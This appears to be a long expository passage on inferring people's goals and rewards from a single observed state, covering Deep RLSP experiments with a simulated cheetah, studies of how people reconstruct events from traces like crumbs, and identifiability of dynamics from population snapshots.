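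A photograph does not contain these totals, so RLSP has to average them over the histories that could have led to the observed state. The observer must also choose which details of the room to include in the state, and this choice can lose information, as timing the commute did. Suppose Alice has passed an heirloom vase and a cheap one, and breaking either would have saved her one unit of effort. She values one of them at five units and the other at zero, and exactly one is broken. If the state records only the number of broken vases, the probability of that state is 0.72 whichever vase she values, so the observer learns nothing about which one she values. If the state records that the cheap one is broken, the odds that she values the heirloom rise by a factor of 148.

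If Alice valued both vases equally, the number of broken vases would be a sufficient statistic for that common value. But the count is poor evidence about whether she does value them equally. If she does, the probability that exactly one vase breaks is at most 0.50, so the count can favour the view that she cares only about the heirloom by as little as a factor of 1.4. Recording that the cheap vase broke would double that factor, even though this detail would not affect the estimate in a model that treats all vases as equal.

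## A simulated cheetah caught in one pose

Exact RLSP has to list every state of the world, which is impossible for a body whose joints can take any angle and move at any speed. In 2021 Lindner and Shah adapted the algorithm to such bodies as Deep RLSP. One of their main test subjects was the cheetah, a two-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The cheetah takes Alice's place. A trained policy makes it run or balance, and the observer has to infer what it was doing from a single instant. An earlier method needed a person to compare 750 pairs of video clips before the same cheetah learned to run forward.

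### Simulating backwards, then forwards

Deep RLSP samples a few likely histories instead of summing over all of them. It builds each history backward by alternating between two learned models. The inverse policy, $\pi^{-1}(a_t\mid s_{t+1})$, predicts which action led to a state, and the inverse dynamics model, $\mathcal{T}^{-1}(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$, predicts the state in which the cheetah took that action. For a cheetah in mid-stride, the inverse policy might predict that the hind leg had just pushed off, and the inverse dynamics model would then predict the pose before the push. Repeating this $T$ times produces one possible history.

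It then starts from the earliest state of that past and simulates forwards for $T$ steps, using a policy trained on the current reward weights. In a world without chance, the gradient is approximately the difference in feature totals, averaged over many such pairs:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0\mid\theta)\;\approx\;\sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi\big(s_t^{\text{back}}\big)\;-\;\sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi\big(s_t^{\text{fwd}}\big)$$

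Here $\phi(s)$ lists the learned features of state $s$. Suppose one of them is speed, and the observed cheetah is moving at 5 units. Ten steps of backward simulation might give it a speed of about 5 at all eleven moments, for a total of about 55. If the current policy moves the legs at random, the cheetah slows down in the forward simulation, and the total might be only 20. The weight on speed rises because of this difference of 35, and the next policy makes the cheetah run faster. As in exact RLSP, the updates stop when the two totals match.

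Lindner and Shah explain that most of the parts are learned from data on the cheetah moving at random, with no human input. The features come from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each state into a few numbers and can roughly rebuild the state from them. No person decides which features matter, but the weights on these features are harder to interpret than a weight on broken vases. The inverse dynamics model learns from the same random movements. The inverse policy learns from the current policy's behaviour, because the most likely past depends on what the cheetah is trying to do. Only the forward dynamics need no learning, since MuJoCo supplies them.

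Inverse dynamics depend on the training runs as well as the physics. Suppose a vase breaks at the fifth state of every 100-state training run. Of the 96 states with a broken vase, only one comes straight after an intact vase. Unless the action gives a clue, an accurate inverse model will therefore assign 99% probability to the vase having already been broken one step earlier. Ten steps of backward simulation would reach the moment of breaking only about one time in ten. Training runs of a different length would change these probabilities, even with the same physics.

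### A past in which nothing happened

Exact RLSP uses what the observer knows about the starting state. For example, if the observer knows that Alice's cards started in their box, exact RLSP rules out every history that begins with a finished house of cards. Deep RLSP doesn't use this information. It simulates backward for $T$ steps without checking whether Alice could have started in the state it reaches.

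This allows the solution, mentioned in the section on different rewards, in which nothing ever happened. Suppose the house of cards is already standing throughout the backward simulation, and the current reward makes Alice leave it alone. The house then stands throughout the forward simulation too, so the two feature totals match and the gradient is zero. The algorithm has found a reward that explains why the house is still there without explaining why anyone built it.

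Lindner and Shah describe a heuristic for restoring some information about the starting state. Their choice of tasks may also have protected them from the problem. A cheetah in mid-stride has moving joints, so any plausible past contains movement. A balanced pole could have been upright all along, but keeping everything as it is happens to be the right behaviour for that task. A house is a harder case because most of what people have done to it stays in place.

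### What one state was enough for

For the main tests, Lindner and Shah used ordinary reinforcement learning to train policies to balance a pole, run or hop. They sampled 1, 10 or 50 states from each policy, gave Deep RLSP only those states, and used the original reward to score the policy it learned. They repeated each test with three random seeds.

In the inverted pendulum task, a policy earns one point for each time step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, up to a maximum of 1,000. Given a single state, Deep RLSP scored 303 on average, with a standard error of 299. With three seeds and no negative scores, those figures are possible only if Deep RLSP nearly solved the task in one run, scoring about 900, and failed in the other two, scoring almost nothing.

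Lindner and Shah also trained the pendulum's models, but not the cheetah's, partly on data from an expert that was already doing what the algorithm was supposed to infer. They did this because a pole pushed at random soon falls over, so random data contain few examples of balancing.

Deep RLSP did better with the cheetah. From one state of a cheetah running backwards, it learned a policy that scored 5,730, or 43% of the 13,361 scored by the policy that had produced the state. The learned policy clearly runs backwards, though much more slowly than the original. Lindner and Shah point out that the task is a little easier than it sounds, because a MuJoCo state contains the velocities of the joints as well as their positions. The observer can therefore see which way the cheetah is moving and how fast, whereas an ordinary photograph of a room contains no comparable information about motion.

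### Was the simulated past needed?

Lindner and Shah also tested the shortcut that failed in the battery world, which rewards similarity to the observed state. Its reward weights are the average features of the $N$ observed states, apart from a scaling factor:

$$\theta\;\propto\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi\big(s_0^{(i)}\big)$$

This similarity baseline scored 12,443 when given one state of the cheetah running backwards. That is 93% of the original policy's score and more than twice Deep RLSP's score.

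Simulating the past was unnecessary for this task, and errors in the learned inverse models may have made it harmful. A steady run looks much the same from one stride to the next, so the observed state represents the whole behaviour well. The state also describes only the cheetah's own body, so it contains nothing like a toy train that moves by itself and could be mistaken for part of the cheetah's goal. Because the reward is linear in the features, it can favour going beyond the observed state in the same direction. For example, if one feature grows with backward speed, a cheetah observed at speed 5 gets a higher reward by reaching 6.

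The two methods disagree when the observed state differs from what the person was working towards, or contains what is left of a resource they used. Suppose the backward simulation of the battery world covers five moments, with 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 spare batteries, a total of 8. An Alice who acts at random hardly ever puts a battery into the train, so the forward simulation shows two spare batteries at all five moments, a total of 10. The difference of −2 makes the weight on spare batteries negative, while the similarity baseline makes it positive. The methods agree in the speed example, where both put a positive weight on speed.

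The clearest evidence that simulating the past helps comes from a small gridworld with hand-written features. The running cheetah experiment shows that learned inverse models can work in a continuous world, but it is a poor test of whether they are worth using.

### Balancing and jumping

Running has an obvious reward, so nobody needs to infer it from a pose. Lindner and Shah also tried skills whose rewards are hard to write down, which they took from an algorithm that trains a robot to make varied movements without any reward. These skills included balancing on the cheetah's front leg and jumping.

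Deep RLSP learned a recognisable version of balancing from a single state. The cheetah stood on the correct leg, though it was not very steady and its head sometimes touched the ground. Learning to jump took about 50 states. The difference makes sense because balancing looks much the same from moment to moment, whereas a jump includes a crouch, a take-off, a flight and a landing, and a cheetah in mid-air could also be falling. Fifty states show most of these phases, but they are closer to a recording with its frames out of order than to a single observed state.

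Neither skill has a true reward to compare against, so Lindner and Shah judged the results by watching videos. The videos can show that the cheetah is roughly balancing, but not that it learned the right reward.

### Why the past was only ten steps long

Lindner and Shah simulated at most ten steps back in these experiments, because each guess is the starting point for the next and errors compound. When they tried 30 steps, the results were worse.

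A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives a rough formula for this growth in forward simulations. If each step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, and one step can magnify a difference between two states by at most a factor $L$ greater than one, the error after $H$ steps grows roughly like

$$\frac{\epsilon\,L^{H}}{L-1}$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $L=1.2$, the formula gives about 0.3 after ten steps and about 12 after 30. A model that is off by 0.01 units per step is therefore still useful over ten steps but useless over 30.

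Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, compared how the system, the data and the model's training affect how fast the errors grow, and found that the system's own dynamics mattered most. Whether the model predicts forward or backward also matters. When *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) trained both kinds of model of the same simulated robots, which was harder to learn varied with the task.

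Friction can make a system easy to predict but hard to trace backwards. A swinging pendulum ends up hanging still however it started, so its final state contains almost no information about its past. If each step shrinks the difference between two starts to 80% of its previous size, errors fade as the simulation runs forward. Running it backwards multiplies the difference by 1.25 at each step, so an error grows about 800-fold after 30 steps.

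The bidirectional method reduced compounding error by starting in the middle of a history and simulating half of it in each direction, so that no simulation had to run the full length. Reward inference can't do this, because the observer sees only the end of the history. The right horizon also depends on the task, since ten steps may cover a stride but building a house of cards takes far longer. Too short a horizon hurts Deep RLSP's predecessor, and a longer one adds errors when the models are learned.

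### Recovering a behaviour and recovering a reward

An algorithm can reproduce the cheetah's behavior without recovering the reward behind it. The MuJoCo tests score Deep RLSP's learned policy in the same body and environment as the original, so they test imitation. Lindner and Shah describe the project as focused on imitation learning, and note that they could use the inferred policy directly only because "human" and "robot" were the same. Their rerun of the gridworlds is closer to a test of the reward, since the robot there had its own task.

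A stricter test is to freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it, preferably in a changed world. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) did this in a world with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was one point for any action taken in a particular state. A version of the algorithm whose learned reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward. Another version, whose reward could also depend on the action, recovered a shaped form of the true reward, like those in the section on different rewards. When the transition probabilities changed, policies trained on the first reward were still optimal, while those trained on the second did only slightly better than acting at random.

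Lindner and Shah report in an appendix that optimising Deep RLSP's learned reward harder led to worse policies, even when the environment stays the same. This may be because the reward and the policy develop together. Each update corrects what the current policy is doing, so the final reward has only been compared with the behaviour of a few half-trained policies. A policy that trains for longer can reach states that none of them visited, where the learned features may mean very little and the reward may be high by accident.

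The problem also affects methods other than Deep RLSP. *EvIL* (2024) found that new agents trained from scratch on rewards recovered by conventional IRL methods were consistently suboptimal, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested rewards that had been corrected with human feedback. New policies trained on them came close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and a pandemic. But with much longer training, the blood-sugar policy got worse and the pandemic policy improved, so the behavior a reward produces depends partly on how long the policy is trained. The paper recommends training a new policy for as long as the reward itself was trained.

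A policy that imitates Alice is of limited use to a household robot, which has a different body and usually a different job. Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* proposes that a robot should treat what it infers from the state as a prior over Alice's reward and update it as they interact. That requires a reward that makes sense outside the behaviour it was inferred from, and the cheetah experiments provide little evidence that Deep RLSP finds one.

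### World models since 2021

Lindner and Shah expected their simple features and inverse models to fail in much larger environments, and hoped that progress in model-based reinforcement learning would supply better ones. Some of that progress has arrived in *LeHami*, where Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a world model on video of simulated mechanical systems. The model represents each state by something like a position and a momentum, and updates them with a rule from classical mechanics that can be reversed exactly. When run backwards from the middle of a recording, the model recovered a pendulum's earlier angles as accurately as it predicted later ones, and stayed well above chance for up to 20 steps. This held even when a motor was pushing the pendulum.

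However, the backward run used the recorded pushes, and in reward inference the observer doesn't know the actions. If every step is reversible, each possible sequence of actions leads back from the observed state to one past, so better physics alone can't rule out any of these pasts. The observer still has to judge which actions Alice would have taken and where she could have started. Yalovetzky and colleagues also list heavy friction as a limitation, because friction lets different states merge, which their rule never does.

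Other recent backward models leave the same gap. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) trains a "reverse world model" that predicts the previous state from the current state and the previous action, and uses it to explain an agent's choices. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) learns backward dynamics only to improve its representation of states, and does not use them after training. *AI in a vat* (2025) shows that many world models have no reversed counterpart of the same kind. An observer can still compute probabilities for past states, but the calculation takes a record of later actions and outcomes as input.

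Video models can work from images alone. *Generating the Past, Present and Future from a Motion-Blurred Image* (2025) uses one blurred photograph to generate three frames from before the exposure, seven during it and three after. The blur shows how things were moving, as the cheetah's joint velocities do. The three earlier frames cover only about a hundredth of a second at the test videos' 240 frames per second. *Can Video Diffusion Models Predict Past Frames?* (2026) trains a model to fill in the frames between two images in either direction. The model is given the first image as well as the last, so it has information about the start that Deep RLSP does not use.

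These systems make good inverse models for real rooms more plausible, but none of them infers a reward. Most work that does infer a task from a single state takes an approach similar to the similarity baseline. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) trains one large model to control a simulated human body. A user can specify a task with the learned features of a single goal state, or with the average features of the states in a demonstration, an average that has the same form as the baseline's formula. The model then produces a suitable policy without further training, although models of this kind can collapse to a few poor policies when their training data cover too little.

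Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, observe that many useful tasks can each be summarised by one goal state, so they reduce IRL to the easier problem of guessing that state from a demonstration. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a video model generate a video of the task being done, picks the most relevant frame, and rewards a robot for getting closer to it.

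Treating an observed state as the goal works when the person has finished, or when any other moment would serve equally well, as with the running cheetah. It would fail in the battery world, because the robot cannot keep the train running and also leave the last battery in place.

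## Cookie crumbs on a floor: how people infer goals from traces

Suppose Alice drops some crumbs while carrying a cookie across a room. People who see the crumbs use them to infer the route she walked, and use the route to guess where she was going. If they instead treated the observed state as her goal, they would conclude that she wanted crumbs on the floor. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) presents a model of this reasoning and compares it with people's judgements.

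### A room with three goals

Each room in the experiments is a seven-by-seven grid with up to three doors and a goal in each of three corners. Some rooms also have inner walls. A visitor enters through a door, walks to one of the goals, and drops a single pile of crumbs on the way. The observer sees the room and the crumbs, and has to infer the door $d$ and the goal $g$.

The likelihood is the sum over histories from the first section, with an extra factor for the crumbs:

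$$P(\text{crumbs at }x\mid d,g)=\sum_{t\text{ through }x}P(t\mid d,g)\;\frac{1}{|t|}$$

Here $t$ is a path from the door to the goal, of length $|t|$. The factor $1/|t|$ means that the visitor is equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point on the path. The visitor is Boltzmann-rational, with a reward of $-1$ per step and a $\beta$ of about 6.7. A step in the wrong direction makes the trip two steps longer, so it is about 600,000 times less likely than a step in the right direction. In practice, the model uses only the shortest paths.

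For example, suppose a room has one door and the visitor is equally likely to want A, B or C. Every shortest path to A has six steps and passes the crumbs. The shortest paths to B have eight steps, and the visitor takes one that passes the crumbs half the time. No shortest path to C passes them. The likelihood is then 1/6 for A, $\tfrac12\times\tfrac18=1/16$ for B, and practically zero for C, so the probability of A is

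$$\frac{1/6}{1/6+1/16}=\frac{8}{11}\approx 73\%$$

This figure depends on how crumbs fall as well as on how people walk. If the visitor instead had a small, fixed chance of dropping crumbs at each step, the longer walk to B would no longer lower B's probability, and A's probability would be only 67%. The figure also depends on what the observer already knows about the visitor: under the original rule, if the observer had thought B three times as probable as A before seeing the crumbs, A's final probability would be 47%.

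### What participants inferred

Lopez-Brau and colleagues fixed the model's settings before collecting any data, so they could not tune it to fit. In the first experiment, 40 participants looked at 23 rooms and used sliders to rate how likely each goal and each door was. Their average ratings correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.94.

People might have reached similar answers without reconstructing any paths, for instance by picking the goal nearest to the crumbs. To test this, Lopez-Brau and colleagues fitted a second model that predicted people's choice of goal from surface features: the distances between crumbs, goals and doors, and the number of doors. Its correlation with people's ratings was only 0.49. However, the researchers had designed the rooms to defeat obvious shortcuts. The surface model also had only 22 other rooms to learn from, and it was trained on which goal people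 rated highest but not on how confident they were. The result is evidence against people relying on these features, but some other simple rule might match their ratings better.

In a follow-up with 160 participants, marks in each room also showed which doors or goals the same visitor had chosen on nine earlier visits. People's judgments correlated with the model's at 0.91, so people combined the crumbs with what they knew about the visitor much as the model did.

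In the second experiment, another 40 participants drew the path they thought the visitor had taken. The share of drawn paths that led to each goal or started at each door predicted the first group's ratings with a correlation of 0.89. This supports the idea that people judge goals by reconstructing events. Each participant drew only one path per room, so only the pooled drawings showed a range of possibilities. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that each person drew a random sample from something like the posterior. But the drawings would also vary if each participant was certain of one path and participants disagreed about which.

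In the third experiment, 40 participants judged whether one or two people had been in a room with two piles of crumbs. A single efficient visitor can account for both piles only if one short path passes through both. The model compares how probable the scene is with one visitor and with two, starting from even odds. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91), compared with 0.19 for a model based on surface features. These figures are imprecise because there were only 15 rooms. The task is much easier than working out the different aims of the many people who have shaped a house or a street.

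### Rooms with no clear answer

Lopez-Brau and colleagues designed the rooms to vary how certain an observer could be. The crumbs in a room may indicate one goal, rule out one goal but leave two open, make one goal somewhat more likely, or fit all the goals about equally well. Sixteen rooms with several doors cover every combination of these four patterns for the goal and for the door. In one room, for example, the crumbs show that the visitor was going to C but not which of two doors the visitor came through. In the ambiguous rooms, people's average ratings were distributed across the possible answers much like the model's probabilities.

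When a room had two piles of crumbs, people rated whether one or two visitors had been there, from 0 (definitely one) to 1 (definitely two). Their average ratings typically differed from the model's by about 0.14 when the evidence was evenly balanced, and by about as much when the answer was clear. The typical difference rose to 0.23 when one answer was only somewhat more likely. Lopez-Brau and colleagues think these rooms were harder because people had to precisely compare the ways one visitor could have left the crumbs with the ways two could.

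An average near the middle of the scale could mean that each participant was unsure, or that half were certain of one visitor and half were certain of two.

### Catching someone partway

Chandra and colleagues tested people on more complicated scenes, with 200 participants per experiment. In one task, someone needs the right key to open the door to a gem. Participants who see this person next to the green key infer that the person wants the gem behind the green door. In another task, a fire alarm has interrupted someone who was spelling a word with letter blocks, and participants have to infer which blocks the person touched. The algorithm's answers correlated strongly with participants' answers on both tasks.

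Besides tracing paths backwards, as described in the first section, the algorithm simulates forwards from the observed state to the goal. Chandra and colleagues compared it with the old method of simulating whole routes, measuring how much probability each put on wrong answers with ten samples. On the simplest grid, the old method put about 6% on wrong answers and the new one about 3%. With the blocks, the figures were 98% and 36%. The new method therefore helps most when few simulated histories lead to the observed state, though ten samples can still leave a sizeable error. Because the method needs so few samples, Chandra and colleagues suggest that people may reason in a similar way, and they propose eye-tracking studies to test this.

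### From a destination to a preference

The goals in the crumb experiments were coloured squares, so participants inferred where a visitor was going, not what the visitor valued. Because the visitor is almost perfectly efficient, the crumbs also don't show how strong the preference is. One trip to the fridge is weak evidence of what Alice would choose tomorrow.

Chandra and colleagues come closer to inferring a lasting preference in an example about food trucks. A hungry student can see a Korean truck but has to walk around a wall to find out that a Lebanese truck is parked on the other side. The observer catches the student beside the wall, heading towards the Korean truck. The algorithm infers that the student likes Mexican food best, although no Mexican truck is there. That preference would explain why the student went to look behind the wall and then turned back. The inference requires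 a model of both what the student wanted and what the student knew at each moment. Chandra and colleagues did not ask people to judge this scene.

Traces can also reveal what someone knew. Lopez-Brau and colleagues imagine a burglary in which drawers and cupboards are open all over the house, but only one valuable object is missing. An observer who models only efficient movement can work out which drawers the thieves opened, while one who also models beliefs can infer that they knew the object was in the house but not where.

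In *The Signature of All Things*, 35 children aged four to six matched a person's state of mind to the traces that person had left. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) explain in a review of this research that children can infer from a picture of a dresser with some drawers open whether someone was searching or just playing, and how sure that person was of where to look.

Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *What happened here?*, found that children also interpret missing traces, by considering how hard it would have been to hide them. For example, lifting an upturned cup full of rice usually leaves grains on the table, while lifting one that covers a few large stones may leave nothing. So a clean table is good evidence that nobody lifted the rice cup, but weak evidence that nobody lifted the cup with the stones.

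Knowing about both behaviour and physical traces may not be enough to connect the two. Lopez-Brau and colleagues cite field research on vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators. The monkeys do not infer from a python's tracks that one is nearby, even if they have seen a python make such tracks.

Jara-Ettinger and Schachner divide inference from traces into three tasks: noticing that someone was there, reconstructing what they did, and explaining why. The crumb experiments leave out the first task, because participants already knew that someone had been in the room. People can get that task wrong, since they tend to see order as a sign that someone was involved, even when nobody was. They may also skip the reconstruction. For example, someone who sees a messy room may decide that its owner is disorganised without imagining anything the owner did.

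The review also notes that people leave objects as messages, such as a small item on a seat to show that it is taken. A model of Alice that left out communication could explain a scarf on a chair only by a wish to have the scarf there. A model that included communication could treat the scarf as a signal to other people. *Inference from social evaluation* (Davis, Allen and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can also reason backwards from social consequences. Participants worked out what someone had done from the praise or blame that person received, and a Bayesian model accurately predicted their answers.

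### How often people are right

Lopez-Brau and colleagues told participants that visitors were equally likely to use any door and would go directly to one goal, and the model makes the same assumptions. The correlation of 0.94 therefore shows that people and the model draw similar conclusions from those assumptions, but not that either would be right about a real visitor, who might wander or stop at two places.

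In *Whodunnit?*, Wu, Brockbank and colleagues asked 90 participants to judge which of two residents of a simulated home had fetched a snack or watched television, then compared their answers with the truth. Participants saw visual evidence such as crumbs and open doors, heard sounds such as footsteps, or got both. A score of 100 meant full confidence in the right resident, and 50 meant no preference. Participants averaged about 61 with one kind of evidence and 69 with both. A perfect score was impossible, because some of the evidence fitted both residents.

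A model that simulates the residents' paths predicted people's accuracy in each scene with a correlation of 0.87, so the model and people tended to do badly on the same scenes. GPT-4, an older language model, scored 60 with one kind of evidence, almost the same as people. But its correlation with them across scenes was only 0.37, so its mistakes matched theirs less closely.

In one scene, the crumbs lay closer to one resident, while the sounds included 10 steps to the fridge and 22 back. Participants who saw the crumbs and heard the sounds did worse than those who only heard the sounds. Wu and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on what they saw, perhaps because looking at crumbs is easier than counting footsteps. They also consider that the crumbs may have made people think of more possible events and so become less certain.

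*MARPLE* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested inferences about longer sequences of events in simulated homes. People did better than both GPT-4 and standard simulation methods. Because the researchers in these home studies generated the residents' behaviour, they knew the right answers, but the results do not show how well people would do with real residents.

Psychologists have tested people's judgements of real rooms, but mostly about personality. In *A room with a cue* (2002), observers rated people they had never met after seeing only their offices or bedrooms. The researchers compared these ratings with descriptions from the occupants themselves and from people who knew them. Observers formed similar and partly accurate impressions, but stereotypes about sex and race accounted for some of the agreement.

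*Expression of personality and relationship quality in couples' homes* used photographs of couples' living rooms. Observers generally agreed about most characteristics, but their impressions matched the couples' own descriptions for only some, such as openness. Agreement between observers is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Neither study tested whether a room reveals what its occupants would choose in a new situation, which is what a robot would need to know.

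*Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) calls inferring recent events from their aftermath "extremely ill-posed" and proposes using traces that people cannot see and that fade within seconds or minutes, such as the heat a hand leaves on an object. A warm cupboard handle would show that Alice had probably just opened the cupboard, which rules out many possible histories. The observer would still have to infer why she opened it.

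## Populations seen only in snapshots

A snapshot is a sample of the states that the members of a population are in at one moment. Even with several snapshots taken at different times, an observer who hasn't followed individual members can't tell which ones moved where. Biologists face this problem with cells. They have to destroy a cell to find out which genes are active in it, so they can measure thousands of similar cells but never the same cell twice.

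### What one snapshot leaves open

*Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots* (Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that the number of cells in a given state changes only when cells move into or out of that state, divide, die, or enter or leave the tissue. A snapshot gives the number of cells in each state, and biologists want to infer from it how cells move between states. Many kinds of movement fit the same numbers, for four reasons that apply equally to a crowd of people.

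A snapshot does not show where individuals enter and leave. A crowd on the street between a station and a stadium could be going to a match or going home. Even an observer who knew that the crowd as a whole was drifting north could not tell whether everyone was strolling north or people were hurrying in all directions, with slightly more going north. People who circle a fountain clockwise can be spread out exactly like people who mill around it. Two people standing side by side may hold tickets for different trains, just as cells with the same gene activity may differ in some unmeasured property that affects what they become.

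Weinreb and colleagues get a unique answer by assuming that the measured state contains everything relevant to a cell's future, that cells do not circulate among states, and that random movement is equally strong everywhere. They also need outside estimates of the strength of that randomness and of the rates at which cells enter and leave the population. In a simulation where they supplied the right values, 200 cells were enough to predict fates with a correlation of about 0.96. With values up to five times too large or too small, the correlation fell as low as 0.77, although the predicted order of the states stayed accurate. In a simulated gene network that oscillates, the method could not predict the fates of uncommitted cells.

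They also applied it to 3,803 blood-forming cells from mice. After they left out one cell type, for which newer studies support the prediction, its predictions correlated at 0.91 with the results of earlier laboratory experiments. The assumptions can therefore work well for a real population, but confirming this required other experiments.

### Reading a landscape as a reward

Without circulation, the cells behave like marbles on a hilly surface that someone keeps shaking. Let $\Psi(x)$, the potential, be the height of the surface at state $x$. A cell's state $X_t$ then changes according to

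$$dX_t=-\nabla\Psi(X_t)\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t$$

The first term, the drift, moves the cell downhill, and faster where the slope is steeper. The second adds random kicks whose variance is $\sigma^2$ per unit of time. If the surface keeps the cells from wandering off, the population eventually reaches equilibrium, in which individuals keep moving but the distribution stays the same:

$$p(x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,\Psi(x)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

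With $-\Psi$ as the reward, this looks like the Boltzmann formula with $2/\sigma^2$ in place of $\beta$. The population gathers where the reward is high, and more tightly when there is less noise. This is only an analogy, because cells don't want anything and the process drifts only towards higher reward nearby, whereas Alice would cross a cold garden to reach a warm study.

In the simplest case, a one-dimensional process is pulled towards zero with drift $-kx$ and has noise variance $s$, so its variance at equilibrium is $s/(2k)$. A slow process with $k=1$ and $s=2$ and a fast one with $k=2$ and $s=4$ both settle at a variance of 1. Doubling both numbers doubles the speed of the process but doesn't change the settled population, so more cells or more snapshots would not help distinguish the two processes.

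Now suppose that all the cells start at zero. After a time $t$ their variance is

$$V(t)=\frac{s}{2k}\left(1-e^{-2kt}\right)$$

At time 0.5, this is 0.63 for the slow process and 0.86 for the fast one, so an observer with a large enough sample can tell them apart. But the observer has to know when the cells started, because the slow process also reaches 0.86, at time 1. RLSP has the same problem when the horizon is unknown.

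### Why a changing population reveals more

Guan, Janssen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gradient-Flow SDEs Have Unique Transient Population Dynamics* that, on any landscape that meets some mild conditions, the drift and the noise strength can both be identified from snapshots if and only if the population is not at equilibrium. Earlier proofs covered only the drift and required the noise to be known already.

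The one-dimensional case shows why. The noise adds $s$ to the variance per unit of time and the pull removes $2kV$, so the variance changes at the rate $s-2kV$. For the slow and the fast process to produce the same snapshots, these rates have to agree:

$$2-2V=4-4V$$

The only solution is $V=1$, the variance at which both processes have settled. If the variance changes during the observation, at most one of the two processes can explain the change.

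On a general landscape, the Fokker–Planck equation describes how the whole distribution $p$ changes:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\big(p\,\nabla\Psi\big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta p$$

The first term on the right represents the drift and the second the spreading caused by noise. Suppose two processes with different noise strengths, $\sigma_1^2>\sigma_2^2$, produce the same snapshots. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

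$$0=\nabla\cdot\big(p\,\nabla(\Psi_1-\Psi_2)\big)+\frac{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}{2}\,\Delta p$$

This equation describes a third, hypothetical process at equilibrium, whose landscape is the difference between the other two landscapes and whose noise strength is the difference between their noise strengths. Such a process has at most one equilibrium distribution, so every snapshot must show that distribution and the population cannot be changing. If the two noise strengths are equal, the earlier result implies that the drifts are equal too.

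The theorem assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere and in all directions, that the landscape is fixed and its slope does not change too abruptly, and that the observer sees the exact distribution throughout some period. *Ordered Diffusion Kernels* (2026) notes that without such restrictions, different combinations of drift and noise can produce identical snapshots. Guan and colleagues show that the result can also fail when the landscape changes continuously. Cells that start at zero and spread through noise of strength 1 have a variance of $t$. Cells with noise of strength 3 and a pull toward zero of strength $1/t$ have the same variance, because it also grows at a rate of $3-2\cdot\tfrac1t\cdot t=1$. By analogy, an observer could confuse steady indifference with a fading attraction.

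Without continuous observation, three different snapshots taken at random times are enough, with probability one, to identify the landscape and noise strength if the observer is choosing from a countable set of smooth landscapes and noise strengths, such as all those a computer can store. In simulations, Guan and colleagues used three snapshots of 2,000 points each and initial guesses of the noise that were wrong by up to a factor of ten. A method that re-estimated the noise recovered the drift better on all five landscapes than methods that kept the initial guess, but every method failed when the population started at equilibrium.

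A wrong guess about the noise also distorts the inferred landscape. If the true landscape is flat and the observer overestimates the noise, they will infer an attraction to explain why the population hasn't spread further. Underestimating the noise produces an apparent repulsion. On real data from human stem cells, however, re-estimating the noise only reduced the average error in predicting an unseen snapshot at 12 hours from 0.694 to 0.683, a difference smaller than the standard error.

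### Movement that no snapshot shows

The theorem assumes there is a landscape. People who circle a fountain can't be going downhill the whole way, because they end up where they started. *Identifying Drift, Diffusion, and Causal Structure from Temporal Snapshots* (Guan, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts with a perfectly round cloud of particles. Noise makes the cloud expand, and it expands in exactly the same way if the particles also rotate around its centre. As a result, no number of snapshots will reveal the rotation, even though the population is far from equilibrium.

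The paper proves that, when drift is proportional to position, snapshots are guaranteed to identify both drift and noise if and only if the starting distribution has no generalised rotational symmetry. Roughly, this means that no rotation leaves the distribution unchanged, even after stretching or skewing the space. Almost all distributions meet this condition, but the bell curve centred on zero, among the most common choices in models, does not.

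*Beyond Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Malysheva, 2026) shows that the usual methods cannot detect circulation, however much data they are given. If the drift can change over time, a drift without circulation can always explain the snapshots, and methods that minimize movement will return that drift. In tests with an artificial rotation, one such method detected none of the rotation at any sample size.

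Circulation becomes partly visible if the cloud changes shape and the observer assumes that one fixed drift explains all the snapshots. For example, an elongated cloud visibly turns. But it looks the same after half a turn, so an observer who takes hourly snapshots can't distinguish a quarter turn clockwise per hour from a quarter turn anticlockwise.

Even detectable circulation can take a lot of data to measure. Nguyen and Malysheva simulated a rotating system with a known noise strength and took five snapshots of 40,000 points each. Their methods still had an average error of about 75% of the true circulation, compared with 100% for assuming no circulation. When they took the snapshots over a period about a seventh as long, the error rose to more than 2,500%, because the cloud of points hardly changed shape between snapshots.

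Another approach gives the population momentum. A population on a fixed landscape cannot return to an earlier distribution unless it is at equilibrium, so it cannot swing back and forth as a flock of birds does. In *A Call to Lagrangian Action*, Guan, Atanackovic and Neklyudov (2026) trained such a model on 50 snapshots of a simulated flock and used it to predict the next 50. Its average error was 1.3, compared with 3.1 for the best landscape method. The model normally needs the birds' initial velocities, but it still forecast well when those velocities were wrong.

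A model can forecast the flock well and still be wrong about individual birds. The paper points out that different individual paths can produce the same snapshots. It conjectures, but does not prove, that snapshots identify the forces on the population.

### A new café

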